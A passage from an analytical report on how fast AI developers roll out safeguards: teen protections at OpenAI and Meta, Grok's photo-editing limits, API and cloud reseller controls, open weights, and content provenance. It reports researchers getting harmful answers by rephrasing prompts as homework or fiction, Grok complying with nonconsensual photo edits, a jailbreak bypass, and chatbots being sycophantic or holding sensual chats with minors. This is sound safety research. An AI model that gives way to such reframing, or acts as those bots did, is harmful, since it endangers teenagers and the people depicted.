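OpenAI combined many of these protections in ChatGPT for Teens, which it began rolling out on 18 August 2026, almost a year after the lawsuit. Anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets this version automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes new parental notifications about eating disorders and a rule that ChatGPT should not imply that it has feelings. ChatGPT for Teens also includes a study mode that guides students through a problem instead of just giving the answer.

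Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to finish most of the rollout within two weeks. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) gives 8 September as the expected date for full availability in Australia. Reaching users was thus the shortest stage, since OpenAI spent far longer deciding what the teenage version should do and building the parts.

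Two outside groups then tested whether the protections worked. One was Common Sense Media, which had helped OpenAI with the parental controls a year earlier. Its researchers had tested accounts registered to teenagers for weeks before the launch, so they could repeat many of the tests afterwards. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in total.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), published on 7 October, reported mixed results. ChatGPT refused sexual role play and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But for prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 23% of its answers, down from 33% before the launch. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. Other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks may have contributed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the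 teenage version caused the decline, but it does show that launching a safeguard doesn't guarantee better answers.

The researchers also used accounts registered to adults to test age prediction. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested the user was a teenager, such as questions about puberty and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned this age in an answer, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version. A week may be too short for a system that looks at patterns over time, but this result seems inconsistent with Altman's promise to choose the safer version when in doubt.

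Parental alerts were also unreliable. No alerts arrived for new accounts, even after an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. Four alerts arrived for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. OpenAI later disclosed that alerts could take several hours to start working on newly linked accounts, which may explain some of the failures, but Fowler reports that others happened well after that period.

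The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a smaller test on four accounts with birth dates that made the users 13. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 41% of 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The researchers then rephrased the prompts that had received safe answers, for example as homework or fiction, which raised the total to 82%. Rephrasing therefore produced harmful answers to about 70% of the prompts that ChatGPT had at first handled safely ((0.82 − 0.41) / 0.59 ≈ 0.69).

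The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained dangerous information, even alongside warnings or a crisis line. A narrower definition would have produced lower figures. They also chose the prompts to probe known dangers, so the percentages don't describe ordinary conversations. But the accounts were registered with a teenage birth date, so the failures can't be due to age prediction.

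The linked accounts produced two alerts for parents in Ireland, one for those in the UK, and none for those in the US or Canada. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm, although in August OpenAI had announced notifications about eating disorders.

The two groups' tests found separate weaknesses that compound. A teenager who has not given their real age gets the full protections only if OpenAI's system first detects their age and then detects the danger in the conversation. If each step worked 80% of the time, 64% of such cases would get the right response (0.80 × 0.80).

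### Meta's chatbot rules for teenagers

On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document of rules for what Meta's chatbots could say. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reported that the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children and to give false medical information. The rules covered the Meta AI assistant and chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*.

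Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. The company said the examples were mistakes and did not match its policies. This is hard to accept in full, because the document was itself the written standard for what the chatbots could say. Unlike OpenAI, which had launched a sycophantic model against its own rules, Meta had rules that allowed the behaviour it later disowned.

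Deleting a passage from a policy takes minutes, but it doesn't change how a trained model behaves. At the end of August, Meta announced "interim changes". It would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or hold romantic conversations with teenagers, and limit teenagers to chatbot characters focused on education and creativity. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) lists "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl" among the characters teenagers would no longer be able to use. Meta spokesperson Stephanie Otway acknowledged that the earlier rules had been inadequate and said permanent changes would follow.

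Meta took longer to introduce parental controls. In October 2025, it announced that parents would be able to control teenagers' conversations with its chatbot characters from early 2026. In January 2026, five months after the Reuters report, it was still easier for Meta to remove the feature than to make it safe enough, and the company said it would suspend all access for teenagers until a new version was ready.

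Meta could recognise many teenagers by the ages on their Facebook and Instagram accounts, so unlike OpenAI, it didn't have to start with a new age prediction system. Its delay is easiest to identify in the first stage, because nothing outside Meta prevented it from banning romantic conversations with children earlier, and it acted within weeks once the rules became public.

Public anger was probably the main reason for the change. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted by Reuters, noted that a platform that lets users post troubling content is in a different position from one that produces it. Meta had long argued about how much responsibility it had for other people's posts, but its own software produced its chatbots' words.

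Meta continued to face legal pressure, not all of it over chatbots. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram.

### Grok's edits of real people's photos

In late December 2025, X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok, and people began asking the chatbot to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly in its replies, often below the woman's original post. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days.

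xAI had reason to expect this. Grok's image generator had included a "spicy" mode since August 2025, and reporters had quickly shown that it could produce sexual images of celebrities.

The company introduced its limits in steps:

- In the first days of January 2026, X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.
- On 9 January, X restricted image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers. People could still edit photos for free in the separate Grok app and on its website.
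- On 14 January, X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. It also promised to block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal.

The first measure left the software unchanged and put the responsibility on users. The second let fewer people make the images on X, but a British government spokesperson objected that it turned an abusive feature into a premium service. Only the third was meant to stop Grok from producing the images.

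Governments were acting at the same time. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, the day X extended the limits to everyone, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, and said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. But X extended the limits two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, so the threat of penalties or further bans probably influenced the company.

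In early February, Reuters published tests in which its reporters asked Grok to alter photos of themselves and their colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed. Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such pictures, but the chatbot still complied with most of the requests despite the limits.

This was a problem of coverage. xAI owned the image model, the app, the website and the social network, and could have put the same limit on all of them, but it started with the channel where everyone could see the results. Someone who wanted to make such a picture could use another of the company's products, and the victim might never find out.

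The delay on X was much shorter than the year OpenAI needed for ChatGPT for Teens, but most of it fell in the first stage. xAI could have switched off photo editing at any time while it built a better filter, as Google had done with QUIC. Instead, it left the feature on for about two weeks and restricted it in steps.

### Rollbacks, restrictions and new safeguards

The time to each change in the table starts at the event that made the problem widely known, except in the GPT-4o row, where it starts at the launch of the faulty update.

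| Change | Start | First measure | Later measure | Where most of the delay arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback | Launch, 24 April 2025 | New system prompt after 3 days | Old version restored after about 5 days | Noticing the problem and deciding to act |
| ChatGPT's teenage protections | Lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls after 34 days | ChatGPT for Teens after almost 12 months | Building and testing, plus outside coordination in the EU |
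| Meta's teenage limits | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | Interim rules after about 2 weeks | Suspension of characters announced after 5 months | Deciding to act, then building a safer version |
| Grok's image limits | Late December 2025 | Paid access only after about 2 weeks | Limit for everyone on X after about 3 weeks | Deciding to act |

OpenAI was both the fastest and the slowest in this comparison because it did different kinds of work, so the results shouldn't be read as a ranking of the companies. In April 2025 it only had to restore software that it had already tested. For its teenage safeguards, it had to estimate the ages of hundreds of millions of people, set rules for subjects on which experts disagree, and arrange for people to review possible emergencies. It couldn't do this by rolling back to an earlier version of ChatGPT, because none had these features.

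Restricting or removing a feature is nearly as fast as a rollback. Meta did this with its chatbot characters, and Anthropic did it when it suspended Fable and Mythos. It needs little testing because the company doesn't have to predict how a new safeguard will behave. But it also removes harmless uses, which hurts a company that depends on the feature. That may explain why xAI first restricted photo editing to subscribers instead of turning it off.

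Control of both ends helped in every case once the company had a change ready to release. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model in about a day, and X could change Grok's replies without an app update. But this control saved time mostly in the last two stages, which were already short for AI safeguards. Although Google and Meta each owned both the client and the server, they had needed years to prepare Google's older services for HSTS and to rebuild Messenger around encryption.

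The timing of the first measures fits outside pressure better than technical difficulty. Parental controls followed the Raine lawsuit, Meta changed its rules when Reuters asked about them, and X tightened its limits as regulators opened investigations. The GPT-4o rollback is a partial exception. Users complained, but OpenAI acted within days, before any regulator could have forced it to. Rolling back was also easy, since few people wanted to keep the faulty update and the old version was ready.

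Public pressure seems more likely to make companies start a rollout than to make them ensure the safeguard works. A company can meet a deadline or quiet a scandal with a visible measure, such as a new settings page. The public can't as easily check whether an alert arrives after a dangerous conversation. Common Sense Media's researchers needed weeks and thousands of prompts to test this.

The length of these timelines also depends on where they start. Except for the GPT-4o rollback, they start when a problem became prominent, though the companies could have known about some of the dangers much earlier. In *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, US senator Edward Markey reminded Zuckerberg that he had written to him about chatbots and young people on 27 September 2023. Measured from that earlier letter, Meta's interim rules took 23 months instead of two weeks.

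## API customers, cloud resale and open weights

OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update by rewriting ChatGPT's system prompt. That could not help people using other companies' apps built on OpenAI models, because those companies write their own system prompts. A model developer has the most control over such apps when they call its API directly, less when a cloud company resells the model, and almost none once people have downloaded the weights.

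### What still runs behind an API

The developer's filters can also cover requests from other companies' apps. In January 2025, outside researchers sent unsafe test prompts to OpenAI's o3-mini model through the API. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) reports that the API rejected many of them for violating OpenAI's policies. The researchers inferred that a filter had caught these prompts before they reached the model.

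The API customer controls the parts closer to the user, such as the instructions, the interface and the rules for opening an account. ChatGPT's parental controls therefore don't protect a teenager who uses another company's app.

The developer may not be able to tell a customer's users apart. OpenAI asks customers to send a "safety identifier" for each user, so that it can trace abuse to one person and is less likely to disrupt access for the customer's whole company. Anthropic lets customers decide whether to send such identifiers.

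### Fixed model versions

Companies often build on a fixed version of a model so that their products don't change unexpectedly. ChatGPT users got GPT-5 when OpenAI made it the default, but an API customer on a fixed version changes models only when it edits its own software or the model's developer retires the old version.

That can take a long time. In November 2026, OpenAI's API documentation still listed versions of GPT-4.1 and o3 from April 2025. Amazon Web Services promises on its *Claude Fable 5* page not to end support for that model before 9 June 2027, a year after its launch. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on Microsoft's service for renting models, along with some older models that Anthropic has marked for retirement.

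An API customer who pins a model version keeps the same weights, but the provider can still change the filters around them. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber classifier in June 2026 and its biology classifier in August, and customers didn't have to move to a new model either time. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so a company that stayed on GPT-4o did not get GPT-5's better answers in mental health emergencies.

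### Monitoring without stored data

A developer can filter single requests without storing them, but needs some record of earlier requests to detect an attack spread over many. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which excludes their prompts and the model's answers from those logs. Those approved become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags. It can also withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, for example to investigate a severe risk.

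OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledged in August that its safety systems evaluated each interaction separately for customers with zero data retention. It previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a possible problem, and the content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or encrypted with the customer's keys. By November, the API documentation included this option.

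Anthropic at first set a stricter rule, making the 30-day retention it introduced with Fable 5 compulsory on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says, "These policies follow the model." The company's consumer apps already retained conversations, so the rule mainly affected businesses with zero retention, including those that used Claude through a cloud company.

Many of those businesses found the rule hard to accept. The day after the launch, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft was limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule.

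In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative the company had worked out with more than 100 customers. Their data can stay in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse it, and alerts go to their own staff. Until this was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention, but the real-time classifiers still applied.

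Anthropic could impose a filter on these customers without their cooperation, but monitoring over time required their data. The safeguard therefore had a third stage, coordination with outside parties, which took months. In the meantime, some customers had weaker monitoring than ordinary Claude.ai users.

### Who runs the safeguards at a cloud company

When a cloud provider resells a model, the provider may run the model, the filters or the monitoring. The division of work differs between clouds, and even between models on the same cloud.

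| Model and service | Filtering | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft, with thresholds that customers can adjust | Microsoft |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic's filters, plus Google's check for images of child sexual abuse | 30-day retention for Fable under Anthropic's rule |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's classifiers, plus Amazon's check for images of child sexual abuse | AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days and may review what its systems flag |
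| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's check for images of child sexual abuse, at least | AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days |

Microsoft's service resells OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under different arrangements. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models itself, and OpenAI can't see customers' prompts. Anthropic operates Claude on the service, even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines, and reviews content that its own safety systems flag. Anthropic can therefore update its filters for Microsoft's customers directly, while OpenAI depends on Microsoft to change the filters around its models.

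Google both develops its Gemini models and sells them through Google Cloud. For Claude, Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that Google's image check is separate from the filters that come with Anthropic's models. The check covers images in requests but not the model's answers.

Amazon seems to have changed how it shares customer data with model developers. In June, AWS's *Data retention* said that customers had to let AWS share their prompts and answers with Anthropic to use Fable 5. By October, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS would store and process retained data without sharing it with the model's developer. The October text is from the documentation for AWS's separate European cloud, so the rules may differ elsewhere.

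If each company keeps its own records, an attacker could split a project across Bedrock, Foundry and Anthropic's API, and no company would see all of it.

Customers can also weaken a reseller's safeguards. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) ran four models through Microsoft's cloud with its content filter at the lowest setting, to study the models with as little added protection as possible. Microsoft also lets approved customers opt out of human review, and warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

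Some features aren't available through cloud resellers. Foundry, for example, lacks Anthropic's automatic fallback, which has a weaker model answer when Fable's classifier blocks a request, so customers who want this have to program it themselves.

### How quickly a cloud company can follow

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a rare chance to measure how fast a change can reach a reseller. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces a notice AWS posted at 9:26 p.m. that evening, saying Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. AWS posted the notice about four hours after the order arrived, but the notice doesn't give the exact time access ended.

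AWS runs the models on Bedrock, so it could withdraw one without waiting for its customers, as it had to with TLS 1.3.

The models' return was almost as quick. Anthropic planned to restore Fable on its own platforms on 1 July and on cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model working there at 3:50 p.m. Japan time on 1 July, when it was still 30 June in California. Two other ways of reaching the model on Bedrock still failed. The test did not check whether the new classifier was working.

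Withdrawing a model is the simplest change a reseller can make, and AWS and Microsoft were both under a legal order to do it. The hours they took don't show how long either company would take to install an optional filter that made its service less convenient.

### Deployment corrections

Researchers had thought about such recalls before any developer had to carry one out on this scale. In *Deployment Corrections* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued that some catastrophic risks may emerge only after a model's release, so developers need a plan for responding to them. Their framework has four phases: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

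*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a report from the same institute, lists the possible corrections. A developer can restrict particular users, limit how often they use the model, remove a capability, forbid a type of use or shut the model down.

Developers have since used most of these measures. Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations and blocks certain uses of Fable. xAI restricted photo editing, and Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its chatbot characters. The suspension of Fable went through all four phases: existing monitoring, a shutdown, a new classifier and a return to service. Companies may have arrived at these measures without the framework, since other online services commonly handle faults in the same ways.

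In the Fable case, if Anthropic had prepared a reliable way to check nationality, it could have restricted some users instead of shutting out everyone.

O'Brien and colleagues also discussed why companies might hesitate, including harm to their business and coordination problems. Both were involved in Anthropic's dispute with its customers over data retention, because Anthropic wanted better monitoring but risked losing business if competitors asked for less.

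Developers still lack a shared rule for how quickly to act. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft considers four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of harmful task it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

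Anthropic promised to start work on preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class, but its announcement gave no deadlines for the rest.

### Downloaded weights

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that anyone can download, modify and use commercially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some companies will need extra safeguards "to replicate the system-level protections" in OpenAI's own products. OpenAI can't make anyone install better safeguards that it publishes later.

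OpenAI therefore had to do its most important safety work before the release. It trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. Even this version did not reach "High" capability under OpenAI's rules. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched it.

Kimi K2.7, from a family of open-weight models made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more recent example. It was one of the models that matched Fable's results when Anthropic investigated the June bypass. Anthropic could block the technique for every Fable user, but Moonshot could add a filter only to its own service, not to copies of the weights on other people's machines.

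People who run an open model can choose from several published filters. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two models that screen text, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for writing rules around a model. These help a company that wants to protect its users, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can leave them out.

Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they train it further on a new task, according to a 2023 paper cited in *Beyond Training*.

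Many people use open models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The host can add a safety filter for all its customers, but another host may offer the same model without one. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences in these safety layers as one reason a model can behave differently across hosts. A large cloud may also apply looser rules to open models than to closed ones. On Bedrock, AWS retains flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models but exempts the open-weight gpt-oss.

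*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, when tested as controllers for health-care robots, 46 open-weight models had a median violation rate of 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for 26 proprietary models. The models also differed in size and age, so openness may not be the cause of the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old proprietary model, had a rate of 93.3%.

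### Comparisons of apps and APIs

Two studies from 2026 compared chatbots with the same developers' APIs. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes with identical prompts from nine benchmarks, including tests of social bias and sycophancy. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and answers were more consistent.

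The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to their API requests and varied other settings, but this did not reliably remove the difference. A safety test through the API is therefore imperfect evidence of how the app behaves, even when both list the same model name.

*Not the Same Protector* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested protective behaviour more directly. It gave each system the same message 30 times, written as if from an upset person who had been injured in a fight. Every answer from the API and the text apps told the person to get medical care. The table shows how many of the 30 answers asked whether the person was safe or hurt, and how many recommended medical care in the voice apps.

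| Model family | Asked about safety, API | Asked about safety, text app | Asked about safety, voice app | Recommended medical care, voice app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 23 | 22 | 25 |
| Gemini | 0 | 28 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT | 0 | 4 | 15 | 21 |
| Grok | 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The apps' replies included questions about safety more often than the API's, but the voice apps' replies recommended medical care less often than the API's. Owning the product evidently doesn't strengthen every protection. The researchers used a single story and tested different models through the API and in the apps (for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through the API and Gemini 3.5 Flash in the app), so some of the differences may come from the models.

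Neither study included a reseller. No published study appears to compare the same safeguard in a developer's app, through its API and on another company's cloud.

Data on how long reported flaws stay open are also missing. For ordinary software, the Zero Day Initiative passes reports of flaws to the companies responsible, gives them 120 days to release a fix, and publishes the dates. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, used these dates to conclude that the time from report to fix had not noticeably changed.

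No similar public record seems to exist for AI safeguards. The Fable case provides one figure, 18 days, but that period starts at the government's order, not on the day Amazon's researchers found the bypass.

Developers were slow even to invite reports of some flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that in 2016 academics published an attack that copies a model by using its answers. In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say clearly that they accepted reports of such attacks.

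### Coverage by channel

To see how these delays affect total coverage, suppose people use a developer's models through four channels, and the developer introduces either a new filter or a new model version with better safety training.

| Channel | Share of use | Filter arrives | New version arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | 60% | At once | At once |
| API customers | 15% | At once | After 180 days |
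| Cloud resellers | 15% | After 30 days | After 180 days |
| Downloaded copies | 10% | Never | Never |

The filter covers 75% of use on the first day and 90% after a month. The new version covers 60% for the first half-year and 90% after that. If a channel has a share *w* of use and the safeguard arrives there after *d* days, it adds

*w* × (1 − *d*/*T*)

to the average coverage over a period of *T* days. Over 360 days, the filter's average is about 89% and the new version's is 75%.

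Making resellers faster helps only a little. If they installed the filter after one day instead of 30, the average would rise by 1.2 percentage points. Persuading API customers to adopt the new version after 30 days instead of 180 would add 6.25 points. Coverage cannot exceed 90% in either case as long as a tenth of use is on downloaded copies.

Coverage would overstate the harm prevented if attackers moved to the downloaded copies. If 40% of harmful requests ran on those copies, a perfect filter everywhere else would stop only the other 60%. The shares in the example are guesses, because developers don't publish a full breakdown of use by channel.

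### The case for open weights

This calculation is too harsh because it counts a downloaded copy without the developer's new filter as unprotected. A hospital that runs an open model may have a better filter for its patients than the developer would have built. Providers' general safeguards can also get in the way of legitimate work. AWS gives the examples of health workers who handle notes from crisis calls and analysts who review threats for the police. If they run a downloaded model, they can inspect and adjust the filter.

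Open weights also make independent research easier. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies often update their chatbots and APIs silently, so a model may change between two tests. A downloaded copy stays the same, so other researchers can repeat the test. They can also read the model's activations, so they could build probes that need little compute, like the ones in Anthropic's latest classifiers.

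Users can benefit when a model cannot be recalled. Anthropic's suspension of Fable interrupted work for customers who had done nothing wrong, over a bypass that the company considered minor. If they had been running a downloaded model, nobody could have withdrawn it in an evening.

These benefits go mostly to people who want the model to behave safely, while the main danger comes from people who don't. How much that matters depends on what the model can do. If attackers could get nearly the same help from already public models, as OpenAI concluded for gpt-oss, one more release adds little danger, and the scrutiny may well be worth it. But that test becomes easier to pass as open models improve. Even if each release adds only a little to the last, a long series of them could give attackers a great deal of help that no developer can take back.

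## Content credentials and signed agent requests

Content credentials and signed agent requests are AI safety mechanisms that, unlike filters, need a second party. Content credentials record where a picture, video or sound came from, but they help only if the website where people see the file keeps the record and shows it. Signed agent requests let a website check which company's AI agent is visiting if the agent signs its requests and the website verifies the signatures.

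The web's history should be a better guide to content credentials and signed agent requests than to filters. It suggests that a company that controls both the generator and the viewer will deploy them first, and that the protection won't extend beyond its products. So far the evidence supports the second prediction better than the first.

### How content credentials work

Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing Content Credentials in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees the standard, which often goes by the group's initials. For an AI image, the process is roughly as follows:

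1. The generator makes the image and writes a record of its origin, including the name of the AI system.
2. The developer's software signs the record cryptographically, so that a later program can detect tampering.
3. The generator stores the signed record in the file's metadata, which is information that accompanies the picture without being part of it.
4. If someone edits the image in a program that supports the standard, that program adds its own entry.
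5. When someone uploads the file, the platform has to preserve the record, check the signature and show viewers the result.

Any program along the way can lose the record by saving the file without its metadata. If each program keeps it with probability *q*, the record survives *n* programs with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.9, it survives five programs only about 59% of the time.

Saving a video without its content credentials takes no skill. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. A user's test in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* found credentials only in videos downloaded without Sora's visible watermark. The two tests don't quite agree, but in both, whether the file had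 credentials depended on how the person saved the video.

The result resembles HTTPS stripping, but a remedy like HSTS wouldn't work here. HSTS relies on the browser having stored a site's policy, and a browser has nothing stored about a picture it has never seen before. A file without credentials also opens normally.

### How SynthID differs

Google introduced SynthID, an invisible watermark, in 2023. Google's generator slightly changes the pixels or sound, and a detector looks for the resulting pattern. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company now uses both watermarks and metadata. Resizing a picture or taking a screenshot can destroy metadata, while a watermark is more likely to survive. But metadata can hold more information, such as who signed the record and how someone edited the file.

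SynthID therefore needs less cooperation from the programs that handle a file, but it still needs a detector at the receiving end. Google chose to build detection into its own products instead of opening a public SynthID portal, according to ARY News' *Google SynthID AI watermarking expands to Chrome and Search*. A public detector would help journalists and platforms, but it would also let an attacker keep editing a picture until the detector no longer found the mark.

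### Adoption at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google owns more of the necessary pieces than anyone else. It makes image and video generators, phones with cameras, a browser, a search engine and YouTube, and it added marks and checks to them over several years:

- In October 2024, YouTube began showing a "Captured with a camera" label on some videos with Content Credentials. PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) notes that creators needed a careful workflow to qualify.
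- The Pixel 10 was the first Pixel phone to attach credentials to every photo from its built-in camera app, as 9to5Google reports. In May 2026, Google said it would extend this to video on the Pixel 8 and later models.
- Also in May 2026, Google added SynthID checks to Search, having already offered them in its Gemini app, and said Chrome would follow within weeks (TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create*).

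By then, Google had put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). The chipmaker Nvidia had adopted SynthID in 2025, and OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs were joining. Google (2026) acknowledged that checking "only works at scale" if more companies watermark what their tools produce.

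OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024, and later to Sora's videos. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and extended its marking to text in the EU in October. It also opened a public checker, which now accepts images, audio and PDFs. OpenAI says people can upload anything, but the tool recognises only files that OpenAI's products have processed.

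Meta owns an image generator and some of the largest platforms for sharing pictures, and sits on the C2PA steering committee. But in March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found that images and videos from the meta.ai website apparently lacked Content Credentials. Meta marked them with a simpler metadata field defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, Instagram recognised some of these images, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

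TikTok had no leading AI generator, but it started labelling uploads automatically from their Content Credentials in May 2024 (Tubefilter, 2024), five months before YouTube introduced its camera label.

### Whether viewers see the marks

For a viewer to see a label, the generator must mark the file, the mark must survive, and the platform must read it and display the result. In the terms of the two-sided adoption formula, the share of AI content that viewers see labelled is

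*m* × *k* × *d*

where *m* is the share that generators mark, *k* is the share of marks that survive uploading, and *d* is the share of surviving marks that the platform reads and shows. Audits mostly measure the product, so a low result doesn't reveal which company is responsible.

In October 2025, the Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight large platforms using their default settings. None of them kept the credentials where users could inspect them. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to open. The Post tested only one clip, so the results don't show how often each platform labels AI content.

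Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran larger tests. In its first audit, in 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). For its second audit, in March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows the share that each platform labelled and whether the platform's owner also made one of the tools.

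| Platform | Owner made one of the tools | AI content labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | No | 67% |
| Pinterest | No | 67% |
| YouTube | Yes, Google | About 50% |
| TikTok | No | About a third |
| Instagram | Yes, Meta | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Owning a generator was not enough to make a platform good at labelling AI content overall. YouTube and Instagram both belong to companies with their own generators, but Instagram came last and was the only platform that had not improved since the first audit. The comparison is imperfect because each platform received content from several companies' tools, so a platform might have recognised its owner's files and missed the rest. The device used for uploading also affected the results.

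Supporting the same standard wasn't enough either. OpenAI and Google both put their marks in C2PA records, but Pinterest detected OpenAI's and not Google's. Drafts of TLS 1.3 had similar trouble, but engineers noticed because connections failed. When Pinterest misses a record, the picture appears without a label.

### Whether owners of both ends move first

Google is the best example of a company that controlled both ends. It had a watermark in 2023 and could build the detector into Gemini without asking anyone. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Gemini with five images from Google's Nano Banana Pro generator after removing the visible watermark. Gemini identified all five as AI-generated. It did poorly on videos from Sora, which did not use Google's watermark at the time.

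OpenAI is the clearest counterexample. It made both Sora and ChatGPT, and by October 2025 it had an internal tool that it said could detect Sora's invisible marks with high accuracy. Yet ChatGPT failed to spot 92% of the fake Sora videos in NewsGuard's test. OpenAI had not claimed that ChatGPT could recognise them. Nothing outside the company seems to have prevented it from connecting its detector to ChatGPT, but it still had to decide to do so, as Google did with HSTS.

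The evidence better fits the prediction that protection ends with a company's own products. Gemini recognised Google's images but not OpenAI's videos, Instagram recognised some Meta images that other platforms missed, and OpenAI's checker covers only OpenAI's files. Protection can also have gaps within a company. The Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor Content Credentials, so videos made with it in other companies' apps could lack both.

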